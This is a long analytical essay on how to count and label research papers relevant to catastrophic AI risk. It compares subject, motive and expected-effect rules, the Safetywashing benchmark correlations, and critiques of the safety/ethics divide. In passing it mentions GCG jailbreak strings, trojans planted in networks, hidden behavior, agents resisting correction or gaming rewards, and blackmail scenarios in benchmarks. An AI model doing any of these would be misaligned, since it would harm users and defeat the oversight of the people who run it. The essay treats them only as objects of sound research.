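*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of 11 classification tasks for language models, provides some evidence on whether strangers can reproduce the database's labels. Riedel was a co-author, and one of the tasks was based on the database. Its instructions repeated the database's criteria almost word for word, including the counterfactual test. Crowd workers received these instructions and 50 labeled examples, then labeled 100 papers, with five people voting on each. The language model GPT-3 received a version of the same instructions and some of the examples.

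The score was macro F1. For each label, F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "TAI safety research" and "not TAI safety research". Always choosing the more common label would score 0.344, which implies that the two labels were almost equally common, so flipping a coin would score about 0.5. The crowd workers scored 0.609 and GPT-3 scored 0.656, neither of which is much better than flipping a coin.

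These results show that written criteria with 50 examples weren't enough for outsiders to reach the same labels as Riedel and Deibel, but they don't prove that motive was the obstacle. The crowd workers didn't know the field, they could have misapplied the task's other criteria, and GPT-3 is a very old model. The workers did even worse at choosing papers for a review of research on charitable donations, where nobody had to guess at motives.

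### Affiliation and funding as a proxy

Since motives are hard to see, a labeler might use a visible proxy, such as who employed or funded the authors. Riedel and Deibel recorded this information but didn't use it as their criterion. They linked a paper to a safety organization if the authors listed it as an affiliation or thanked it for funding, and occasionally they relied on the organization's word.

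Riedel and Deibel's figures allow a rough test of the proxy. In 2019, 73 of the 92 formally published or preprinted technical papers that met their criteria had a link to a safety organization. In 2020, 50 of 82 did. Measured against the database's own labels, the proxy's recall fell from 79% to 61%. The true recall was probably lower in both years, because Riedel and Deibel searched much less thoroughly outside these organizations.

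The proxy would also have distorted the trend. The number of papers with a link fell by almost a third between the two years, while the number without one rose from 19 to 32. Riedel and Deibel warned against drawing strong conclusions from the drop because they were probably missing many papers from 2020.

More recent data point the same way. In the 2026 LessWrong dataset of conference papers, about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers, or roughly a quarter, had a verified link to a safety organization, training program or funder. A search of the papers' front matter and acknowledgments for a list of these groups found the links, and a language model checked each match. The share fell from five out of nine in 2019 to 150 out of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% or so of affiliations, which would barely change these shares.

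A label that required such a link would drop 804 of the 954 safety papers from 2026. The field would appear to have grown 30-fold since 2019, although the number of safety papers grew more than 100-fold. Some of the 804 may deserve to be dropped, since a broad subject rule classified them as safety papers and nobody knows how many of their authors were thinking about catastrophe. But it's hard to believe that almost all the researchers who care about catastrophic risk work for, or receive funding from, an organization on the list.

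The proxy is especially bad at finding the researchers Riedel's fourth requirement was meant to protect. A researcher who avoids mentioning TAI because colleagues would find it strange is less likely to have a safety organization on the title page. An acknowledged grant sometimes identifies such a researcher. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers in the LessWrong dataset, 12 times as many as the next philanthropic funder. But Riedel and Deibel point out that BERI, which supports research on existential risk, doesn't require researchers to credit it.

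The proxy also produces false positives. DeepMind and OpenAI employ many people who don't work on catastrophic risk, and a funder's reasons for paying for a project may differ from the researcher's reasons for doing it.

### Hidden motives and stated concerns

Much of this trouble comes from trying to detect motives that authors don't state. Stated concerns are far easier to label. If an abstract says that a method is meant to stop advanced AI systems from deceiving their developers, one labeler can point to the sentence and another can check it. Silva's "motivation gate" takes a similar approach despite its name. It scores how central a concern is to the title and abstract rather than judging why the authors wrote the paper.

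A rule based on stated concerns would still catch some papers that a narrow subject rule misses. A paper on image classifiers might look like ordinary reliability research until its authors explain that they are using a small model to study a problem they expect in much more powerful ones. The rule would miss papers whose authors don't mention such concerns, and it would be easy to game, because anyone can add a sentence about catastrophe, and doing so may please a funder. A labeler can reduce gaming by requiring, as Riedel and Deibel did, that the paper's contents also inform the stated problem.

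The counterfactual test is a poor way to measure how much research bears on catastrophic risk. A sound proof about neural networks will protect people equally well whether its author was worried about extinction or needed a thesis topic. The test would also exclude some papers about catastrophes that AI might cause. For example, a biosecurity team that tests whether today's chatbots can help someone make a pathogen may have no interest in transformative AI, and would have done the work without it. Motives do matter for some other purposes. A donor comparing organizations wants to know what they do that others wouldn't, and a worried researcher may want to find others who share the worry. The test makes sense for these uses, even if its results are unreliable.

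## Judging relevance by expected effect on risk, including dual-use and indirect work

A funder who wants to make an AI catastrophe less likely cares about a paper's topic and its authors' motives only as clues to whether the paper will help. An expected-effect rule skips the clues. A paper counts if a well-informed person would expect it to lower the chance of catastrophe:

expected effect = chance of catastrophe without the paper − chance of catastrophe with it

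The rule works in cases where the other two fail. With it, a labeler can include a method for detecting deception that would work on a powerful model and exclude one that wouldn't, regardless of why anyone wrote the paper. A paper can also get a negative score, which is useful if some research presented as safety work increases risk.

The trouble is that nobody can measure either quantity in the formula, so a labeler needs a workable substitute.

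### The Future of Life Institute's definition

The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, comes close to an expected-effect rule. It covers two kinds of research.

One kind of indirect work is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research could minimize that risk. A paper might list technical problems and argue that solving them would make extinction less likely, or argue that an existing list is misguided. ETO would exclude many of these papers because they are research agendas.

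The other is technical research that "could, if successful, assist humanity in reducing the existential risk" from AI to extremely low levels. Examples include giving AI systems objectives that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks. Interpretability and verification also count, but only to the extent that they help people analyze whether a system's future behavior, perhaps in unfamiliar situations, could cause an existential catastrophe. So a method for explaining loan refusals wouldn't qualify merely by being in the same subfield as a method for finding hidden goals.

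Research on preventing non-existential catastrophes, such as car collisions or racial discrimination in predictions of reoffending, doesn't automatically count as relevant. Neither does research on making AI systems generally more competent. Either can still count if it belongs to "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying them to minimize existential risk".

This condition suits a grant-maker, who can read the plan and question the applicant. It's much harder to apply to a corpus, because a plan may span several papers and may never be published. Two papers with identical contents could also get different labels because only one team had a plan, which is also the main difficulty with judging by motive.

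The words "could, if successful" also make the definition broader than an expected-effect rule, because they leave out the chance of success. Research that would solve the whole problem qualifies even if it will almost certainly fail. In another respect, the definition is narrower than the label. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed tens of millions of people but left humanity able to recover would not be an existential catastrophe, so research on preventing it wouldn't automatically count under the definition.

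### The X-Risk Analysis questionnaire

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a 15-question sheet for researchers to complete about their own papers.

The first eight questions concern the long-term effect on advanced AI. Researchers explain how they intend the work to reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly and which contributing factors it affects "diffusely". They also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Then they tick a box for each of four weaknesses that applies:

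- The results are fragile, for example because they rest on strong theoretical assumptions.
- No practical system could plausibly do the task much better than people.
- The approach depends heavily on human reliability.
- It trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic value.

The next six questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, then must name a way it might hasten capabilities or existential risks. Four more boxes cover, for example, whether the work advances ordinary capabilities tasks, or goals like reasoning, planning and helpfulness. The last question invites other clarifications.

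The question about diffuse effects conflicts with ETO's requirement that a paper bear "directly and proximately" on safe operation. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on safety engineering, where analysts have largely stopped looking for a single root cause of each accident. They argue that requiring a direct link between a paper and a particular failure wrongly excludes remote and indirect causes. The contributing factors they list include safety culture, the cost of safety features and competitive pressure, so a paper on why AI companies cut corners would easily count as relevant.

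The questions about balance come from a worry about *capabilities externalities*, which are gains in general capabilities that arise as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. A researcher who improves a model's score on a safety test may have changed only the property being tested, or may have made the whole model smarter. A smarter model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend measuring both the safety goal and an indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet, and reporting whether the balance between them has improved.

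Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sheets for five papers as examples. One was a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers more robust by training them on worst-case distortions. Under Silva's codebook, this paper would probably be labeled as reliability work. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect it to catastrophe by analogy. A powerful AI system with a badly specified objective would search for ways to score well without doing what people want, much as an attacker searches for images that fool a classifier. A method that helps classifiers withstand attackers might therefore help make objectives harder to game. They concede that the particular distortions in the paper may be unrelated to objectives. In its favor, they note that the method lowers ordinary accuracy and increases the computation needed for training, so it hardly advances capabilities.

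The argument is reasonable, but much of it also applies to thousands of other papers on adversarial examples. A labeler who accepts the analogy for one paper will find it hard to reject most of the others.

Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that answers to individual questions don't settle whether a paper is relevant. They give no rule for combining the answers, so two labelers could fill in a sheet identically and still disagree about the label. All five examples are papers they consider risk-reducing, including two of their own, so a labeler can't see what a failing sheet would look like. In a forum discussion, one defender of the sheets argued more modestly that a standard form makes researchers commit to specific claims that others can challenge and acknowledge when a safety paper is mostly about capabilities.

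No published count of papers appears to have used either the definition or the sheet to label its corpus. The Future of Life Institute refers applicants for its PhD fellowships to the definition and the eligibility criteria, so it uses the definition to screen people and proposals. The sheet would be laborious to use on a corpus, since completing one for each of Silva's 69,290 papers would take more than a million answers, and the 2,182 safety papers alone would take 32,730.

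### Dual-use papers

A dual-use paper has a result that can both reduce catastrophic risk and advance AI capabilities. In arms control, the term usually refers to technology with both civilian and military uses. Hendrycks and Mazeika give two examples. Pretraining, or first training a model on a large general dataset, began as a way to make models more accurate, but it also made them more robust. Research on truthfulness has a safety goal, but one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, which is also a goal of capabilities research.

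For a paper like this, the expected effect is a difference between two guesses:

net effect = risk removed by the safety gain − risk added by the capabilities gain

Suppose a labeler thinks the first term is between 1 and 5 on some scale, and the second between 0 and 4. The net effect, the first minus the second, could be anything from −3 to +5, so two labelers who agree on both ranges could still give the paper opposite labels.

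A method can improve the reported balance between safety and capabilities and still increase risk. If it raises robustness by 10 points and general ability by 2, the balance has presumably improved, but risk falls only if the gain in robustness reduces it by more than the gain in ability increases it. Nobody knows how much robustness is needed to offset a given gain in ability.

It's also unclear how much risk to attribute to a single paper that advances capabilities. Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field, which is advancing them anyway. But if the rest of the field would soon have made the same advance, a dual-use paper that makes it first adds little risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason this way in the sheet for one of their own papers, on moral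 behavior in text-based games. They had sped up text generation with the language model GPT-2 to run their experiments, and they judged the effect on capabilities to be small because other tools already gave similar speedups. A labeler who applies this reasoning to every paper will find few harmful dual-use papers.

### One paper under three rules

The best-known dual-use case is probably *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by Paul Christiano and colleagues. They showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which behavior was better. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the system then trained to do what that model predicted people would prefer. Developers later adapted this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to chatbots.

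| Rule | Label | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, ETO's definition | Counts | Reward specification and alignment with human values are listed topics |
| Subject, only topics named for a catastrophic threat | Doesn't count | Game-playing and simulated robots aren't a threat or a defense against one |
| Motivation, "these authors wouldn't have written it" | Probably counts | The method began as safety research |
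| Motivation, "nobody would have written it" | Unclear | Companies later had strong commercial reasons to develop such a method |
| Future of Life Institute's definition | Depends on the plan | It resembles both a listed example and an excluded direction |
| Expected effect | Disputed | Whether better control outweighs faster progress |

The Institute's definition is hard to apply to this paper. The paper is about giving AI systems the right objectives, which the definition lists as an example, but it also helps agents perform tasks better, which doesn't count without a plan. A labeler would have to find out what the paper's authors intended to do next.

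Under the expected-effect rule, the case for the paper is that people can't write down most of what they want as a formula, and a system that learns what they want from their judgments is less likely to pursue something else. But the method also made chatbots more useful, which may have sped up the development of more dangerous models. Hendrycks and Mazeika criticize this line of research specifically, arguing that because users prefer smarter models, training a language model on users' preferences about summaries, answers and computer code can amount to making it more generally intelligent.

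Filling in the sheet wouldn't resolve the dispute. A skeptic could tick the box for ordinary capabilities tasks, since Hendrycks and Mazeika list Atari scores as an indicator of general capabilities. They could also tick the boxes for helpfulness and dependence on human reliability. A supporter could accept all three ticks and still think the paper reduced risk.

### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

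Two years after publishing the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger team that tried to settle such disputes with data. In *Safetywashing*, the team (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflect how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting progress on capabilities as progress on safety.

They began with a table of scores for *m* models on *b* capabilities benchmarks, which covered such things as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, then

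capabilities score of model *i* = *B*ᵢ₁*w*₁ + *B*ᵢ₂*w*₂ + … + *B*ᵢ_b_*w*_b_

This one number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 capabilities benchmarks for the 26 chat models in the study. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 100% if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The team treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

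In these results for chat models, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What the score reflects | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
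| Chatbot Arena | Winning public votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities. These included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two benchmarks of human preference, which are the most relevant to the 2017 paper. They concluded that a lab can improve its scores on such alignment benchmarks without making anything safer. They also found intuition to be a poor guide, because people make similar arguments for studying every kind of robustness to attack, but older tests that use altered text correlated with capabilities and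 jailbreak tests didn't.

The models in the study are now old, with Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B near the top of the range. A later paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the finding. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that separated the models poorly or had formatting problems. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with one another, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The paper's main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

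Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, a problem that can't be seen from correlations with capabilities. A test's format could matter more than its subject, and benchmarks graded by a language model tended to give similar results whatever they were about. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, has questions like who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. An abstract's claim that a method improved "bias" or "refusal" scores is therefore weaker evidence of a change in those behaviors than a labeler might assume.

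The correlations also depend on the scoring method and the models included. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's behavior is unsafe. When Wang and colleagues scored models on both safe and unsafe records, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.16 when they scored the same models only on recognizing safe records, but this safe-record correlation had been 0.85 for their first nine models.

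It was also unclear whether the relationship was positive or negative. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. In a larger group of 40 that included the original models, the correlation was −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show whether it had really changed.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a different check, altering a model's apparent personality to see whether its safety score changes while its general knowledge stays the same. If so, the benchmark probably measures something besides capability. This check is closer to what a labeler needs because it changes one model instead of comparing many.

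### Why the correlation doesn't settle a paper's relevance

A correlation across models describes a benchmark, and a paper usually presents something else, such as a method. Ren and colleagues provide the clearest illustration themselves. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which combines two things:

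Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The Brier score's refinement term gets smaller as a model becomes more accurate, so performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. A measure based on calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%. But Ren and colleagues point out that the Brier score may isolate calibration well when a researcher compares two methods on the same model. A paper that does this could report a real improvement in calibration, even though the correlation across models would make its benchmark look like a measure of capability alone.

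Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to ignore norms such as holding the model constant, and that people are tempted to raise a popular metric by building better models. These are good reasons to design better benchmarks, but they don't show that a particular paper did anything wrong.

Much the same applies to scalable oversight. QuALITY measures reading comprehension, so better models unsurprisingly do better on it. Someone might use the same passages to test whether a judge who hasn't read them can find the right answer by listening to a debate between two AI systems that have. The important result in that paper would be whether the debate helped the judge, which the 88.8% figure doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues are right, though, that a higher score on the questions alone would be weak evidence of better oversight.

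A low correlation with capabilities also proves little, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero and no bearing on catastrophe. The WMDP biosecurity score has an almost perfect negative correlation with capabilities, and Ren and colleagues consider it a good safety benchmark because making a model more capable lowers its score. Desai and colleagues ignored the sign of the correlation when they tested whether a benchmark belonged under a different concept, and on that approach WMDP would look like a measure of capabilities. A labeler can't learn from either approach whether a paper on removing dangerous knowledge from a model would stop anyone from making a weapon.

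A high correlation does suggest that a safety property may improve as models get more capable, without any help from safety researchers, so a funder might prefer to pay for something else. But many papers have no benchmark to correlate with capabilities. Ren and colleagues left out areas such as transparency and the detection of hidden behaviors planted in models because these had no well-established benchmarks, and most theory and policy research has none either.

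### Indirect and unintended relevance

A paper is indirectly relevant if its effect on catastrophic risk depends on further research or on other people using the result. Theory usually works this way. For example, someone proves a theorem about how agents with certain objectives behave, someone else turns it into a test, and a company eventually uses the test on a model before release. Verification is similar, because a method that proves something about a small network doesn't reduce catastrophic risk until other people extend it to large ones.

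If a path has four independent steps, each with an even chance of succeeding, the whole path has about a 6% chance of success. The paper could still matter, since a 6% chance of preventing a catastrophe would be very valuable. But nearly every paper in computer science has some path to safety. A faster way to multiply matrices makes safety experiments faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of diffuse factors includes documentation, audits and job rotation, so a labeler could use it to connect a study of hospital management to AI catastrophe. An effect rule that accepts indirect relevance therefore needs a somewhat arbitrary cutoff.

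The most difficult cases are results that help with safety unintentionally. In 1981 and 1982, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won the US championship of a science-fiction war game by exploiting a loophole in the rules. Lenat was studying how a program could discover useful rules of thumb. Safety researchers now recognize his result as an early example of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. A motivation rule would exclude the paper on Eurisko, and a labeler using a subject rule at the time might have filed it under game-playing.

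One forum contributor has proposed systematically searching the wider AI literature for such "unintentional" safety research. The contributor considered hiring experts to read it, though there are probably too few qualified people, and crowdsourcing, which would probably produce many bad suggestions. The contributor's most promising idea was to train a language model to pick out papers and explain how they relate to safety, then improve it using safety researchers' ratings of its suggestions.

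The contributor wrote this when ChatGPT was new, and worried that language models couldn't understand AI research well enough. That is probably a smaller obstacle now, but the contributor also worried about mistakes by the people rating the suggestions, and that problem remains. Raters might miss a subtle connection, and the model would then learn to leave out similar papers. They might also overrate a line of research and teach the model to favor it. Nobody has a list of all the accidental safety results in the literature, so it would be very hard to measure how many the model missed. Counting the relevant papers would require that number, but a mining project could be useful without it, because a researcher can benefit from one valuable old paper without knowing how many others exist.

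### How to record indirect and dual-use papers

A labeler who can't give these papers a confident yes or no has at least four options. The options lead to quite different results for Neural Cleanse, another paper for which Hendrycks and Mazeika completed a sheet. Neural Cleanse presents a way to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a neural network and triggers with a particular input.

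The labeler could exclude every paper without a direct effect. This rule is simple and keeps the count small, but it would probably exclude Neural Cleanse and most theory.

The labeler could give papers fractional weights, such as 0.2 for Neural Cleanse. This seems to suit a question with no sharp boundary, but the meaning of the total depends on what the weights measure. If a weight is the probability that a paper is relevant, the weights add up to the expected number of relevant papers. If it is the size of the paper's contribution, the total isn't a number of papers. In both cases, small weights on large subfields have a big effect. Few labelers could say whether 0.01 or 0.05 is the better weight for the 4,406 papers in Toner and Acharya's cluster on adversarial examples, but the first adds about 44 to the total and the second adds about 220.

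A separate "indirect" label avoids this false precision. Readers can include or exclude the indirect papers and see how much the total changes. But Neural Cleanse would still share the label with the theorem and the faster matrix multiplication, so labelers need a rule for when a connection is too remote.

Finally, the labeler could record the causal path. For Neural Cleanse, Hendrycks and Mazeika say, in effect, that a method for finding planted trojans might lead to methods for finding hidden behavior in advanced AI systems, which would let people deal with it before it does harm. They add that the work could prove irrelevant if today's trojans are very different from real hidden behavior in those systems. Anyone who disagrees with the label can then point to the step they doubt. If researchers later learn that trojans are a poor model of hidden behavior, they can find and relabel every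 paper that relied on that step.

Recording the path is the most informative option but also the slowest. A sensible compromise would be to use a subject rule to find candidates, mark each one as direct, indirect or dual-use, and write out the path only for the indirect and dual-use papers. Weights can be left to any reader who needs a single total.

### Effects change with time and with the user

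Even a carefully recorded path describes what someone expected at a particular time. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness benchmarks may have measured a distinct property in earlier models but now mostly track general performance. A paper that improved scores on one of them could have been a reasonable safety contribution when it appeared and an unremarkable one a few years later. The preference-learning paper might also get one label from someone judging by what was known in 2017 and another from someone who has seen how companies used the method. Researchers who count papers by expected effect should therefore state the date from which they judge it, or the trend over time will mix changes in research with changes in hindsight.

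The effect also depends on who uses the result. GCG, the jailbreaking method in the table of correlations, automatically finds strings of text that get models to produce harmful content. Developers can use it to test a model before release, but criminals can also use it to get harmful content from released models. In the sheet for their paper on anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behavior), Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the technique could help catch people misusing AI but could also help a totalitarian regime stay in power. They think the benefits outweigh this risk, but someone more worried about permanent dictatorship could disagree while accepting every technical claim in the sheet.

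Experts may well differ on such judgments, and events are unlikely to show who was right. If no catastrophe happens, it will still be unclear which papers helped prevent one. Even for the preference-learning paper, which has had nine years of use, far more than most papers in a corpus, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

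## The case against a separate catastrophic-risk category

Anyone who labels papers as relevant to catastrophic risk, whether by subject, motivation or expected effect, has already accepted that such research deserves its own category. Some researchers object to that separation, for different reasons and with evidence of varying strength.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating AI safety as mainly an effort to prevent existential catastrophes. They worry that this could exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that safety is only about extinction, and turn people who doubt extinction scenarios against safety measures in general. In their view, AI safety continues a much older tradition of making aircraft, medicines and computer systems safe, and the focus on existential risk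 may overshadow decades of engineering work on reliable AI.

To support this view, they surveyed mainly peer-reviewed research. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes that cover many disciplines, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained an AI term, a word linked to a stage in a system's life (from design to removal), and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on November 1, 2023, and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers.

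The review kept 383 papers after screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts. It excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, that were too specific to one application, or whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI. The last condition tests stated motives, unlike Riedel and Deibel's, which tests hidden ones.

They found eight types of risk, listed here from most to least common:

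| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on corrupted images |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can see how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what a system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks safety limits while learning |
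| Adversarial attacks | Someone tampers with inputs or training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behavior | An agent resists correction or tampers with its own reward |

The few papers directly about existential risk fall under the last and smallest type. One of the two papers chosen to represent the largest type is a benchmark of robustness to corrupted images. It appears to be the Common Corruptions paper, which Riedel expected to drop from the TAI database.

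The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed work on safety covers far more than existential risk, but the search terms influenced the result. "Robust" is a standard word for methods that tolerate noise and outliers, so searching for it will find many papers on such methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out forum posts and most preprints, where much of the research on existential risk appears. A literature review also can't establish whether the focus on existential risk has driven anyone away or made anyone resist safety measures.

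They also don't want people to stop studying existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh writes that a credible safety agenda must keep low-probability catastrophes "on the radar" while giving prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce. Anyone who wants to keep track of catastrophic risks needs some way to find the research on them. The review is therefore a good argument against using "AI safety" as another name for research on catastrophe, but a weaker one against labeling that research.

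### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva has a more fundamental objection, which draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. Silva argues that AI safety does the same by classing harms that would reach this man as catastrophes and harms to Black people as bias. If so, the distinction between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely.

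Silva illustrates this attitude with a 2023 interview with Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues cease to matter.

Silva had a language model check whether the abstracts of safety and ethics papers mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in one sentence. 246 of the 2,182 safety papers did (11%), compared with 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics papers (78%). The share of safety papers hardly changed as the field grew, but it varied by topic, from 2% in interpretability to 22% in red-teaming and 46% in auditing.

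In these figures, mentioning catastrophic risk alone didn't count as mentioning harm to people, so an abstract about stopping an AI-designed pandemic could fall among the 89% even though a pandemic would kill people. The high figure for ethics is unsurprising because the codebook defines ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups.

The codebook also affects where research on race ends up, since by default it sends papers on social bias in language models to ethics. Silva admits that the finding that research on race belongs to ethics is therefore "partly true by construction", and doesn't rest the argument on it. The study instead uses three measures that are meant to be independent of the class label:

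- **How often safety papers discuss race.** Eight of the 2,182 mention it, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black or African-diaspora communities.
- **The words that abstracts use for racial harm.** Of 254 papers focused on race, three describe the harm in safety terms, either alone or alongside ethics terms.
- **Where papers on race appear.** Three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254, although they account for only 2.5% of the corpus. The four machine learning conferences published 30.

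The first measure isn't really independent, because someone has to decide which papers are safety papers before counting how many mention race. A codebook that put more bias research under safety would give a higher number. The vocabulary measure is better, but an abstract about racial bias will almost always use the word "bias", which is one of the most common terms for harm in ethics abstracts. Publication venue depends least on the codebook, but the study looked for race only in papers it had already classed as ethics or safety, so it may have missed relevant papers at the machine learning conferences.

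The most persuasive evidence comes from a handful of papers about methods meant to make AI safer. They found that filtering toxic language, detecting hate speech or training models to behave well can harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers present these harms as ethics problems, even though they are side effects of safety work.

None of this measures severity. Silva doesn't compare similarly severe harms to different groups, which would test whether the line between safety and ethics depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. But the codebook gives the argument some support, because it lists threats by kind and sets no minimum size. A paper on AI helping someone make a chemical weapon counts as safety even if the likely attack would kill only a dozen people. A paper on a health algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care counts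 as ethics even if hospitals use the algorithm on millions of people. A rule with an explicit threshold, such as a number of deaths, would be easier to defend against this criticism.

### Sorting by stage of deployment

Another complaint is that a catastrophe label doesn't show whether researchers studied AI systems that people use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, which a language model sorted into eight categories.

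Only two of the eight categories are based on stage of deployment. One covers alignment before release, and the other covers risks after release, such as addictive chatbots and phishing with models. The remaining six are topics, including privacy and security, and testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues consider most testing research to be pre-deployment. The two language models they used to check this classified only about 15% to 35% of it as substantively post-deployment.

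One study found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. A separate keyword search looked for high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and for problems such as misinformation and persuasion. It matched 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on how AI influences behavior covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots.

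The 4% and 6% are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the safety papers. They may be too low because the keyword lists were short. The terms given for medicine are hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so the search could miss a paper that mentions only doctors and patients.

Recording the stage of deployment can reveal gaps in research that would be missed with a catastrophe label alone. Suppose a labeler finds 50 papers on safeguards that stop chatbots from helping with biological weapons. All 50 would get the same label whether the researchers tested the safeguards only in a lab or also in products. Strauss and colleagues point out that products other developers build on a company's model may lack many of the safeguards in the company's own chatbot. As of April 2025, they knew of little or no published research on how widely or how well those developers add their own.

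That gap matters for catastrophic misuse as well as for everyday harms. But labeling papers by stage alone wouldn't reveal it either, because research on biological weapons would be mixed with research on manipulative advertising, so the stage label works best alongside a catastrophe label.

### What a narrow label is for

Defenders of a separate category can reply that some questions need a narrow label. A funder deciding whether to pay for another study of AI and biological weapons wants to know how many already exist. The funder couldn't get that number from the eight types of risk in *AI Safety for Everyone*, or from the eight categories of Strauss and colleagues, who might file such a study under testing or security.

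They can also reply that labeling papers doesn't rank problems by moral importance. Someone can count papers on AI-assisted pandemics and still believe that racial discrimination is the more urgent problem, just as a hospital can count its cancer patients without implying that heart disease matters less.

Critics of the divide between safety and ethics have found labels useful too. For their analysis in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to divide papers into safety and ethics. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers and found that 95.4% of those they could classify didn't engage substantively with the other field. They want the fields to work together on shared problems, but they accept that separate agendas can be valuable because researchers can pursue independent lines of inquiry.

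In that study, almost all the titles and abstracts that used words about catastrophic risk belonged to the safety papers, which suggests that the category describes a real difference between the fields. But many of the papers that engaged most with the other field discussed catastrophe in their full texts, often to question how others frame or prioritize it. A codebook should therefore state whether a paper arguing that catastrophic risk is exaggerated counts as research on catastrophic risk. Excluding such papers would make researchers who write about the risk seem to agree more than they do.

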